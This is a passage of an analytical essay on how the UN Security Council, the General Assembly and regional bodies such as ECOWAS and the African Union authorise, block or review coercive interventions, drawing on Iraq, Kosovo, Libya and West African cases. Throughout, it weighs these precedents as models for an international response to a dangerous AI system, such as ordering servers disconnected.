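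In April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a Bahraini draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, and fear of a loose mandate was still a reason, or at least an excuse. The draft asked states that use the strait to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships, according to Dnews' *Βέτο Κίνας*. A Russian envoy called it "carte blanche" for further aggression, while the US ambassador accused Russia and China of shielding Iran, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026). A draft on an AI emergency would probably have a better chance if it specified the servers to disconnect and left out the phrase "all necessary measures".

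### Stopping what the Council has started

A state that regretted letting the Libya resolution pass could not withdraw its consent. The resolution had no end date, so stopping the operation required a new decision, which France, Britain or the United States could veto. The American lawyer David Caron had named this problem the *reverse veto* in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. The Council needs at least nine votes and no veto to start a measure. If the measure has no end date, one permanent member can then keep it going indefinitely by vetoing any resolution to end it, even if the other fourteen members come to think it is a mistake.

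The sanctions on Iraq show how long that can last. In August 1990 the Council banned almost all trade with the country. After the war over Kuwait, Resolution 687 of April 1991 set no expiry date for the ban on Iraqi exports, which would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its prohibited weapons. By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax the sanctions, but American officials had said that the sanctions would remain while Saddam Hussein was in power. The United States did not need to cast a veto, because the other members knew that it could. The trade sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam.

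The sanctions on Iraq had no end date, but the programme that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine had to be renewed about every six months. The November 1990 permission to use force also had no end date, and in 2003 the American and British governments argued that it had revived and covered their invasion. The Secretary-General agreed with a reporter that the war was illegal.

Caron was concerned with trust and wanted institutions to deal "in the ordinary course of business" with the circumstances that make accusations of illegitimacy persuasive, as quoted in *Legitimacy, Collective Authority and Internet Governance*. A sunset clause does this by making a measure's supporters win the argument again if they want to extend it. When the measure permits the use of force, the renewal vote matters as much as the first.

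But a sunset clause also gives each permanent member the power to end a measure, even one that almost everybody wants. The mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara was due to expire on 31 October 2026. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* describes two rival drafts the day before, both of which would have extended the mission for a year. The American draft, which also made autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks, won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft, which made no other changes, won three votes. The mandate therefore lapsed because of a disagreement about the terms of its renewal. Le Reporter's *De nombreux pays expriment, devant l'AG de l'ONU, leur regret* (2026) reports that the European Union's ambassador complained of a hasty withdrawal with no proper transition. If an order to keep a dangerous AI system offline expired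 in the same way, the operator could turn the system back on.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used the reverse veto. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that had complained could veto that vote. This *snapback* restored the sanctions in September 2025, after Russia and China had failed to delay it. The two governments now say that the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and in 2026 they vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored compliance, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

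| Rule in the resolution | Result of a deadlock | Power of one permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| No end date (Iraq, 1990) | The measure continues | Can keep it in force |
| Sunset clause (Western Sahara, 2026) | The measure ends | Can end it |
| Snapback (Iran, 2015) | The old measure returns | Can bring it back, if it is a party to the deal |

In 1993 the Council's Resolution 841 on Haiti, which Chesterman describes, set a date for sanctions to begin unless the Secretary-General reported that they were unnecessary. The sanctions could also return later if the Secretary-General reported that the leaders of Haiti's coup had broken their promises. This gave the Secretary-General standing authority within a system of prior approval, and it addressed both delay and deadlock because no member had to vote again. Chesterman doubts that members will readily agree to such provisions after the quarrel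 over Iran.

A clause could also let any nine members end a measure, with no veto. This would prevent the Iraqi problem without creating the Saharan one. The members most determined to keep a measure going would have the most reason to reject the clause.

### Ways round a deadlock

When a veto blocks the Council, the matter can go to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly gave itself this role during the Korean War by adopting *Uniting for peace* (UN General Assembly, 1950) by 52 votes to 5 with one abstention. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The resolution allows an emergency session within 24 hours of a request from any seven Council members or a majority of all UN members.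 The number of Council members required rose to nine when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen. The Council's request is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

The procedure worked quickly over Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a draft resolution the next day. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, which opened a day later. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia did not comply.

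The Assembly can recommend sanctions or force, but cannot order any state to take part or any target to submit. Lawyers disagree about whether its recommendation can make an attack lawful if the Charter would otherwise forbid it. A country defending itself and allies who come to its aid do not need the recommendation. In the example of countries A to D, the Assembly could, within a couple of days of a veto, urge B and C to disconnect the servers on their territory. That would help if B and C were willing but wanted international support to justify doing so. If B refused, the Assembly could do little except increase the political pressure on it.

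A second General Assembly procedure, Resolution 76/262 of April 2022, does even less. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto, and the country that cast it may speak first. States had used the rule 15 times by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. The rule is meant to make vetoes embarrassing, and so perhaps rarer. Each debate ends in a factual report, without a decision or recommendation, so it cannot authorise anything. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also lasted less than the ten working days allowed for calling a debate.

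States can also act without approval, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999, or through regional organisations.

### The veto as a brake on war

Chesterman calls the veto the "Faustian bargain" that made the UN possible. The victors of the Second World War would not have joined an organisation that could order a war against them. This reasoning is stronger now that all five permanent members have nuclear weapons. Without a veto, nine states could have authorised an attack on Russian forces in Ukraine. Deadlock is much better, because either their allies would have carried out the decision and risked nuclear war, or nobody would have carried it out and the Council's orders would have lost credibility everywhere else.

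This is a good argument, but it covers only some vetoes. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. It was the sixth such American veto since October 2023, according to TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'*. Neither that resolution nor the renewal of a small mission in Western Sahara was likely to start a war between great powers. The veto also doesn't stop a permanent member from going to war itself. Peters records in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia repeatedly vetoed drafts on its own military activities in Ukraine, in 2014 and again in 2022.

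One response is to treat the veto as a power that its holders exercise on behalf of others. Peters's *Power, Procedures and Periphery* attributes this idea to the legal scholar Devika Hovell. On this view, a permanent member that casts a veto out of self-interest breaches a duty to the international community. No court enforces such a duty, and any formal change to the veto needs the consent of all five permanent members. Some critics are also ambivalent, such as the African Union, which opposes the veto in principle but wants it for any permanent seats that Africa receives.

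If the five permanent members each let 90% of justified measures through, deciding independently, their vetoes would still block 41% of such measures, by the earlier calculation for unanimous votes. More could fail for lack of the nine votes required. Blocking that many may be acceptable if it prevents an air strike on a data centre in China or the United States, which could turn an AI emergency into a nuclear one. Disconnecting rented servers in the same countries carries much less risk of war, but under Article 27 a single permanent member can veto that too.

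## Kosovo 1999: force used without approval and judged afterwards

In March 1999 NATO, the American-led military alliance, went to war against Yugoslavia without asking the Security Council to approve it. Its members wanted to stop Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. They expected Russia and China to veto any resolution authorising force, so they never put one to a vote. The war could therefore be judged only afterwards, and nobody had agreed in advance who would judge it, what standard they would apply or what the penalty would be.

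### From demands to bombing

The Council had been making demands of Yugoslavia for a year. It imposed an arms embargo in March 1998. In September it demanded a ceasefire in Resolution 1199, which passed by 14 votes to none with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). In October, Resolution 1203 endorsed agreements that allowed international monitors in Kosovo and NATO surveillance flights over it. The Council adopted all three resolutions under Chapter VII, but none of them authorised states to use force if Yugoslavia disobeyed.

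NATO itself threatened force. Peace talks in France collapsed in March 1999, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. The Council met that afternoon, and the United Nations' *NATO Action Against Serbian Military Targets Prompts Divergent Views* (1999) records that some states called the strikes a blatant violation of the Charter, while others said they would prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Two days later the Council voted on a draft from Russia, Belarus and India that condemned the war as a "flagrant violation" of the Charter and demanded an immediate halt. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999).

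The war ended after 78 days of bombing, as vLex's *Security Council Authorizes UN Presence in Kosovo* (1999) notes. Yugoslavia accepted peace terms on 3 June. On 10 June NATO suspended its air strikes and the Council passed Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration. During the war, Yugoslav forces had driven more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo, most of whom soon returned. Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombing had killed about 500 civilians.

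Six months passed between Resolution 1199 and the first air strike. NATO's problem was deadlock, and a faster Council would not have solved it.

### Two votes that fell short of approval

Defenders of the war can point to both votes as signs of consent. The 26 March vote is the weaker evidence, because the draft could not have passed. France, Britain and the United States were all taking part in the bombing, and any of them could have vetoed an order to stop. This protection works like the reverse veto, except that a permanent member that starts a war without seeking approval never has to win a vote to authorise it.

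The size of the defeat is some evidence of political support for the bombing, since seven of the twelve states that voted against the resolution were outside NATO. But the twelve gave different reasons. Slovenia would have preferred the Council's authorisation, but argued that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary, not exclusive. Argentina could not accept a text that ignored the earlier resolutions and the humanitarian situation. Among NATO members, the Netherlands maintained that the bombing followed directly from Resolution 1203, while Britain called it an exceptional measure to prevent a catastrophe. The Council declined to condemn the bombing, but it did not authorise it either. China, India and Russia, which together had about two-fifths of the world's population, all opposed the war.

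Resolution 1244 has a better claim, because Russia voted for it. It passed by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining, and authorised a security force to use "all necessary means". But that authority covered the troops who would enter Kosovo after the Yugoslav withdrawal. The United Nations' *Security Council, Welcoming Yugoslavia's Acceptance of Peace Principles, Authorizes Civil, Security Presence* (1999) reproduces the full text, whose main provisions never mention the air war. An annex refers only to the "suspension of military activity". At the meeting where the resolution passed, Yugoslavia's representative still called the war aggression. Whatever Russia thought of the war, it had good reason to support a settlement that stopped the bombing and gave the Council a role again.

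The Council did much the same after the American-led invasion of Iraq. In May 2003, Resolution 1483 recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and gave them various tasks. Hardly anyone believes the Council thereby approved the invasion, which suggests that managing the aftermath does not count as approval. The Council had earlier come closer to endorsing an intervention retroactively when it praised a West African force in Liberia. A treaty on AI emergencies should specify what counts as approval after the fact, or states will argue over it in the same way.

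### Illegal but legitimate

The best-known verdict came from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which had no official powers. Göran Persson started it in 1999 as prime minister of Sweden, which was not then in NATO. According to *Whither Kosovo?*, its chair and co-chair were free to choose the other members, and the thirteen experts, from eleven countries, settled their own mandate. The chair was Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia.

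In its 2000 report, excerpted by Balkan Witness, the commission concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it beforehand. The commission considered it legitimate because diplomatic options were exhausted and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The commission believed that the two sides' minimum aims were irreconcilable, and that Russia's rigid commitment to veto any enforcement was the main factor forcing NATO to act without a mandate. It also found that NATO's threats of force had violated the Charter.

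The commission proposed criteria for future cases to close this gap between law and legitimacy. There must be severe and sustained violations of human rights, or great suffering caused by the collapse of a state. The main aim must be to protect the victims, and the intervention must have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The commission also asked for a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, collective action, strict observance of the laws of war, and enough resources to complete the work after the fighting. No principal UN body should have formally condemned the intervention.

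Some of these criteria are hard to apply even to Kosovo. Most of the expulsions took place after the bombing began. The commission held that NATO had not provoked them, but that the bombing had created conditions that made them feasible. A permanent member can also easily avoid condemnation, at least in the Council, by vetoing the resolution. And states that intervene can take on obligations that last for decades. RFE/RL reported that the commission expected Kosovo to keep depending on NATO for its defence.

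### Other states as the jury

In *Recourse to Force* (2002), the American lawyer Thomas Franck proposed a way to excuse an illegal intervention without changing the rule against it. He compared Kosovo to an English case of 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The court held that necessity did not make the killing lawful and convicted them of murder, but the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison because of their desperate situation.

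On Franck's account, a state that intervenes without approval admits that it needs an excuse. The prohibition on force still stands, and the state that broke it must prove extreme necessity. Other states then act as a jury, through the Security Council, the General Assembly, the courts and ordinary diplomacy. They may respond with only mild criticism if the facts convince them, but otherwise they can condemn the intervener, impose sanctions or refuse to recognise the results.

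The comparison to a jury describes the reaction to Kosovo fairly well, but jurors have no stake in the verdict and states usually do. In 1979 Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. Both regimes had murdered enormous numbers of their own people. Year after year, the General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Cambodia, and the ousted Cambodian government kept its UN seat. No UN body condemned Tanzania. Vietnam was an ally of the Soviet Union and an enemy of China and the United States, which probably mattered more than any difference in how necessary the two interventions were.

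Robert Keohane gives a more general test of review after the fact in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*. Those who hold power to account need information about how it was used and the ability to impose sanctions. No reviewer of the Kosovo intervention had both and also judged whether NATO should have gone to war.

| Reviewer | Verdict on the decision to go to war | Power over the states involved |
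|---|---|---|
| Security Council, March 1999 | Refused to condemn it | Binding orders, subject to three NATO members' vetoes |
| Prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, 2000 | None; declined to investigate how NATO had bombed | Could charge individuals with war crimes |
| Independent commission, 2000 | Illegal but legitimate | None |
| International Court of Justice, 2004 | None; found that it had no jurisdiction | Binding judgments |

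The Council voted two days after the bombing began, when there was very little to review. The commission had more than a year of evidence but could not impose sanctions.

Many governments thought that even a sympathetic verdict would do harm, because more states would break the rule if they expected to be forgiven, and strong states were in the best position to try. In April 2000 the Group of 77 rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the Charter or in general international law. The group had 133 developing countries as members, many of them former colonies of the states that now proposed to intervene.

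Russia later proved them partly right. In his 2022 speech announcing the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade without the Council's approval and accused Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. Russia would very likely have invaded anyway, but the precedent gave it an argument and made Western objections easier to dismiss as hypocrisy.

At the UN's World Summit in 2005, six years after Kosovo, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to use force for this purpose through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", which meant a return to prior approval. An international commission had proposed restraint in using the veto and criteria for intervention, but the summit adopted neither.

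### Iraq: an intervention based on a false claim

By then the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq. Their legal argument relied on the Council's 1990 resolution, but their main public justification was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left in March 2003, days before the invasion. Their head, Hans Blix, had asked for months more to continue inspections.

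The Americans searched Iraq themselves afterwards and found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons and no active nuclear programme. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that this failure, together with the chaos after the invasion, all but ruled out further wars of this kind. That prediction proved wrong in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

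Iraqis suffered most of the war's harm. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018), a study of preventive war, cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them in the war's aftermath. About 4,500 American soldiers also died. The United States paid over 80% of the war's early costs, whereas other countries had paid about 80% of the costs of the war over Kuwait, which the Council had approved. Acting without approval was therefore expensive, but none of that money compensated Iraq for the mistake. Britain's official inquiry, which had no power to penalise anyone, reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

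After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council set up a compensation fund in 1991 and financed it with a share of Iraq's oil revenue. By 2022 the fund had paid out $52.4 billion. An international system can make a state pay compensation for a wrongful war if the state has lost the war and the permanent members agree, but no one could have imposed such an arrangement on the United States for invading Iraq in 2003.

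By the first section's cost formula, prior approval suited Iraq well. The threat was not imminent, so waiting a few months would have done little harm (a low d), and inspectors on the ground had a good chance of exposing the error (a high f). The harm from acting on a false alarm, C, was also far greater than the governments involved had expected.

### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to design rules under which governments would face consequences for such errors, whether they wanted to act or stopped others from acting. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) deals with military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They thought the existing rules were too strict, because a veto can block justified action, and also too lax, because nobody holds the Council's members responsible if they approve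 a war on bad evidence.

Before using any force, a state that proposes preventive war agrees to conditions in a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the Security Council. According to Banta, it has to show that someone is planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. It also agrees to accept an evaluation afterwards. Michael Doyle, a political scientist with a similar proposal, would weigh the expected harm, its likelihood, the legitimacy of the response and the legal record of both sides, and would let more of one factor make up for less of another.

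After the action, an impartial body investigates whether the state's claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. A permanent member could veto an unfavourable report, so Buchanan and Keohane borrow a solution that Franck had suggested for disputes over weapons inspections in Iraq. The Council would decide in advance to treat votes on the inquiry's members, findings and penalties as procedural, which would rule out a veto.

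A state that acted without justification would pay compensation. Since a powerful state might promise to pay and then refuse, it could deposit the money beforehand, as the United States and Iran arranged in their 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis. If the state's troops were occupying the other country, it would lose most of its say over how that country was run, but would still have to provide security, food and medical care.

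States that had opposed an intervention would face the same scrutiny of their claims. If the inquiry found the action justified, they might have to contribute to reconstruction or peacekeeping. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept an equivalent burden, such as serving as medics.

If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own procedures for presenting evidence beforehand and reviewing the action afterwards. Buchanan and Keohane contrast the whole arrangement with Article 51 of the Charter, under which a state that uses force in self-defence reports on its own action, the report does not have to meet any criteria, and the state faces no consequences if the report is unconvincing.

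Suppose, using the numbers from the first section, that country D would suffer 100 units of harm if it ignored a real alarm, and that needless action would do 20 units of harm, all of it in country B. Without penalties, D loses nothing by acting on even the weakest alarm. If D has to compensate B for its mistakes, acting is worthwhile for D only when 100p exceeds 20(1 − p), where p is the chance that the alarm is real. This means p must be above one in six. A state that had to pay for the consequences of blocking D would stop blocking at the same value of p, so both sides would have a reason to judge the evidence honestly.

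This depends on D believing that the penalties will be enforced. If D expects to escape payment three times out of four, the threshold falls from 17% to about 5%. A deposit of the full 20 units brings the threshold back to 17%, provided that somebody can make D pay the deposit.

### Who would judge, and who could make them pay

The theorist Richard Tuck doubted that any such body could bind powerful states unless it came close to being a world sovereign, as Banta recounts in a survey of the debate. Buchanan replied that states wanting to use preventive force have a strong incentive to accept the rules because they need allies and credibility. The Iraq war gives some support to both views. Washington sought the Council's support for months and was hurt by failing to win it, but it went to war anyway. A government prepared to do that would probably also have refused to make a deposit.

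Choosing the judges would be just as difficult. The Kosovo commission's members were chosen by a chair and co-chair whom no international body had elected, and Yugoslavia had no say. If the parties chose the panel after a war, they would repeat the quarrel that caused the deadlock. It would be better to appoint a standing panel before any crisis, when states do not yet know whether they will be accusing or accused. Even a standing panel would struggle to judge whether a preventive war was necessary, because a successful one removes the best evidence that it was. Inspectors can establish whether a government had chemical weapons, but not whether it would have used them five years later.

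The penalties for blocking are harder to defend than the penalties for acting. In 2003 Cameroon and Chile had seats on the Security Council but no intelligence services that could check American claims about Iraq. A small state in that position might abstain rather than risk having to pay, even if it had good reasons for doubt. The scheme would then weaken the scrutiny it needs to catch false alarms.

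The philosopher David Luban warned that any general rule permitting preventive war would license too many wars. Buchanan answered that this was a reason for caution but not a conclusive objection. Steven Lee's early critique, *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), disputed the moral argument. Banta reports that Lee and others also pointed out that many supposed examples of preventive war were really humanitarian interventions, limited strikes or responses to imminent attack. If so, the case for a new and dangerous rule permitting preventive war is weaker than it looks.

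Banta's own objection concerns what happens after victory. He argues that the occupation of Iraq would probably have led to looting, resentment and insurgency even if the evidence of Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been solid, a coalition of democracies had approved the invasion and Washington had accepted a review. By a common rule of thumb, stabilising a country takes 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 500,000 for Iraq. The United States never had even 200,000 there. Banta thinks the planners would still have sent too few, because announcing a force of 500,000 in advance would have looked like a plan for conquest. This is a thought experiment, and more help from other countries might have changed the result more than Banta allows. But it shows that a government can be right about the threat and still do more harm than good, and no deposit could compensate for half a million deaths.

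The same scheme looks much more practical for milder measures. If D has servers in B disconnected because of a false alarm, B's cloud customers lose a few days of service. Accountants can estimate the damage, and a deposit could cover it. Investigators could also examine the disks and logs to see whether a dangerous AI system had been running there, whereas bombing the data centre would have destroyed much of that evidence.

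The theorist Peter Sutch objected that the fallback to a coalition of democracies would give some states special rights to govern others, when international law treats them as equals. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of the idea because Russia and China would see the coalition as a hostile alliance and might stop cooperating on other matters. The two scholars came to prefer agreements in which a democratic government consents in advance to intervention on its territory, by partners it has chosen, if violence overwhelms it.

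## West Africa and the African Union: intervention agreed in advance

By 2000, African governments had written this kind of advance consent into treaties. In the preceding decade, West African forces had twice intervened first and dealt with the Security Council later. The first intervention was in Liberia, where by August 1990 rebels controlled most of the country and President Samuel Doe held only part of the capital. On 7 August, five members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a bloc in which Nigeria is by far the largest power, decided to send a force. They did not ask the Council for approval before it landed on 24 August.

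In January 1991 the president of the UN Security Council issued a statement commending the bloc's efforts. In *Resolution 788* (1992), adopted 27 months after the landing, the Council called the situation in Liberia a threat to peace, recalled Chapter VIII of the Charter, which deals with regional organisations, and welcomed the bloc's work towards a settlement. It condemned attacks on the West African troops and banned arms deliveries to Liberia, except those meant for the force. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, according to UN Security Council records.

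The resolution therefore supported the force as it stood in 1992. It did not address whether ECOWAS had needed permission to land in 1990, and it did not grant that permission retroactively. The Council probably avoided the question deliberately. Calling the landing illegal would have undermined troops doing a job the Council did not want, and other regional blocs would have taken a finding of legality as an invitation to intervene before seeking its approval.

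The same question came up in 1998, when a Nigerian-led force restored the ousted president of Sierra Leone. Some lawyers read a later resolution as retroactive authorisation. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias reject this reading in *The Niger Coup and the Prospect of ECOWAS Military Intervention* (Lieber Institute, 2023), because they think the Council must authorise force explicitly and beforehand. By that standard, the praise for the Liberian operation did not make that operation legal either.

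### What the members agreed to

In December 1999 ECOWAS leaders signed the *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping and Security*. Article 25 lists the triggers for the mechanism, which include aggression, internal conflict that threatens a humanitarian disaster, massive violations of human rights, and the overthrow or attempted overthrow of an elected government. The last item is "any other situation" that the Mediation and Security Council chooses, so the list hardly limits the Council.

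That council has nine member states and no vetoes. It can meet when six are present, and it decides by two-thirds of those present, so four governments could in theory send troops into another country. *Writing the Script?* (Hartmann and Striebinger 2015) points out that a majority can do this against the will of the country concerned. Members promise to release standby units immediately on request. The bloc must inform the United Nations of a military intervention, but the protocol does not require it to ask permission first. A state leaving the protocol must give a year's notice and remains bound during that year.

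Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, covers the whole continent but allows intervention on narrower grounds. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. An amendment would add serious threats to "legitimate order", which could cover coups, but Svicevic notes that it had not come into force.

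Under both treaties, members consent in advance to intervention on their territory, so the target's refusal has no legal force, at least on paper. A regional body must still approve each intervention beforehand, so neither treaty creates a pure standing authority.

### The conflict with Article 53

Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. The usual argument that interventions agreed by treaty don't need this authorisation rests on consent. Foreign troops do not breach the Charter's ban on force if a state invites them onto its territory. If a state can give that invitation during a crisis, it can arguably give it years earlier by treaty. An intervention under the treaty would then have the state's consent and would not be enforcement action. Buchan and Tsagourias accept this argument for both ECOWAS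 and the African Union.

Lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to intervention in advance by treaty. In 2011 the Institute of International Law, a body of senior scholars, resolved that military assistance under a treaty still requires a fresh request in each case. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS' Threat to Use Force in Niger* argues that this requirement would make the African treaty clauses pointless. But it also says that a state can revoke its consent at any time, whatever the treaty says, because consent to foreign troops rests on sovereignty. Buchan and Tsagourias think consent to the African Union's powers lasts until the state leaves the organisation.

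Whether the treaty consent still holds then depends on who may speak for the state. If soldiers have locked up the president, it holds as long as the president is still the lawful government, and probably lapses if the soldiers have become the government. Just Security mentions, but does not endorse, a proposal to bar a regime that has just overthrown a democratic government from revoking consent.

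The intentions of the African Union's founders are also unclear. Mpunga Biayi and Badinga Citala, in *La compatibilité de l'article 4(h) de l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, conclude from the article's wording and history that the founders did not mean to challenge the Charter system, while Amvane thinks the Union could act without prior authorisation in some circumstances. Governments have good reason to worry about abuse. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it claimed that a 1960 treaty gave it a right to intervene.

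### Four attempts to use the authority

| Case | Trigger | Decision | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 11 December 2015: attacks on barracks, then killings | 17 December (6 days); dropped on 29 January 2016 | None |
| The Gambia | 9 December 2016: president rejects his election defeat | 17 December (8 days) | 19 January 2017 (41 days) |
| Niger | 26 July 2023: coup | 30 July, ultimatum (4 days); 10 August, order to deploy (15 days) | None |
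| Benin | 7 December 2025: attempted coup at dawn | Same day | Same day |

Burundi had been in crisis since April 2015, when President Pierre Nkurunziza decided to seek a third term. After violence on 11 December, in which at least 87 people reportedly died, the African Union's Peace and Security Council quickly authorised a force of up to 5,000 for six months and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it (African Union, *Communiqué*, 2015). If Burundi refused, the council would recommend that the Assembly intervene under Article 4(h). The council also asked the UN Security Council for a supporting resolution under Chapter VII, so the Union did not rely on advance consent alone.

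Burundi called the force an invasion. By then the threat to send it already looked weak, because the head of the Union's commission, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, had written to the UN on 19 December that planning assumed Burundi's consent. Ban (2015) passed this on to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*. The Peace and Security Council met again on 29 January, this time as heads of state, and said in the African Union's *Communique* (2016) that sending a force would be "premature".

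The International Crisis Group's *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016) gives the best account of the reversal. Ambassadors had 24 hours to clear the December text with their governments, and according to one official, only about a third of member states' ambassadors sent it to their capitals. No country had promised troops. The East African standby force could officially deploy within 14 days, but a Western diplomat estimated that it would need at least six months to set up its systems for Burundi. Some leaders with poor human rights records also feared that others might one day use Article 4(h) against them. *AU and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) gives similar weight to that fear and to Burundi's skilful lobbying.

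The Institute for Security Studies' *Are African heads of state dropping the ball in Burundi?* notes that the December decision did not need a second review. The ambassadors had the legal power to approve a force, but they depended on their presidents to supply the soldiers.

Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia was one of the leaders who opposed sending troops without Burundi's consent. Less than a year later he lost an election, conceded, and then withdrew his concession. ECOWAS leaders resolved to take all necessary measures to enforce the result. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. The UN Security Council backed the bloc's efforts the same day, "by political means first", without authorising force. Troops crossed the border, fought briefly with Jammeh's soldiers, and stopped to give him a last chance to leave. He flew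 out of the country on 21 January.

The intervention in The Gambia succeeded, but it is a poor precedent for advance consent. Senegal supplied most of the troops, but Buchan and Tsagourias report that it did not claim a right to restore democracy. It said that its forces had entered The Gambia by mistake.

The coup in Niger met the protocol's trigger just as clearly. ECOWAS imposed sanctions, gave the soldiers a week to reinstate President Mohamed Bazoum and threatened force. Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, replied that they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war on them. Nigeria's Senate urged President Bola Tinubu, who chaired the bloc, to find a political solution. The deadline passed on 6 August. Four days later ECOWAS leaders ordered the standby force to deploy, but it never did.

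Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left a year later. The threat of invasion was one of their grievances, but Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* also points to the bloc's pressure on them to hold elections. The bloc's rules on coups therefore no longer cover three countries where soldiers have recently taken power.

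### Benin in a day

In Benin, soldiers seized the state television station at dawn and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon's government was still functioning and sent Nigeria two requests. State House's *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria's Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (2025), a statement from the Nigerian presidency, reports that Tinubu first sent fighter jets to help drive the plotters out of the station and a military camp, and then sent ground troops. Benin asked that the troops carry out only missions its own commanders had approved. The coup had failed by evening.

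African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the Benin operation the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol. The procedure was quicker than the one set out in the protocol. ECOWAS's *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025) cites the protocol's trigger for attempted coups and says that the bloc's chair ordered the deployment "after consultation" among members of the Mediation and Security Council, but does not mention a vote. The order named troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire, but DW's *Benin* (2025) reported their deployment after Benin's government had announced that the coup had failed. Four days later about 200 foreign soldiers were in the country. According to SpaceWar, a news site, Benin's foreign minister said they had come at the end of the day to help with the "clean-up".

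Nigeria used its jets for the urgent part of the intervention, and Benin's request was enough to make that lawful without a treaty. A column in TheCable, *Tinubu's Benin Republic expedition*, argues that no standby force was in place at the time and that an "ECOWAS force" is often just a Nigerian one.

Nigerian law also gave the president a standing authority. The constitution normally requires the Senate's consent before troops fight abroad, but if the danger is imminent, the president may send them first and seek consent within seven days. President Tinubu asked within two days. allAfrica reported that the Senate agreed by voice vote, without debate, when Nigerian forces were already in Benin. A review that quick is unlikely to catch a mistake, though a refusal would at least have put pressure on Tinubu to bring the troops home.

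### Where the deadlock went

No Security Council veto stopped any of these four operations, so the treaties did reduce one kind of deadlock. In theory, the West African voting rule also makes agreement on a real threat more likely. If each of nine members recognises a real threat 80% of the time, as in the first section's example, at least six of them will agree in 91% of real cases. Five permanent members of the Security Council with the same judgement would all agree in only 33% of real cases.

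But in both Burundi and Niger, the competent body approved a force and then no government sent one. An ambassador risked little by voting yes, while a president who sent troops risked casualties, a wider war and a precedent that might one day be applied to their own country. Advance permission moved the deadlock to the decision to send troops, where no voting rule could break it.

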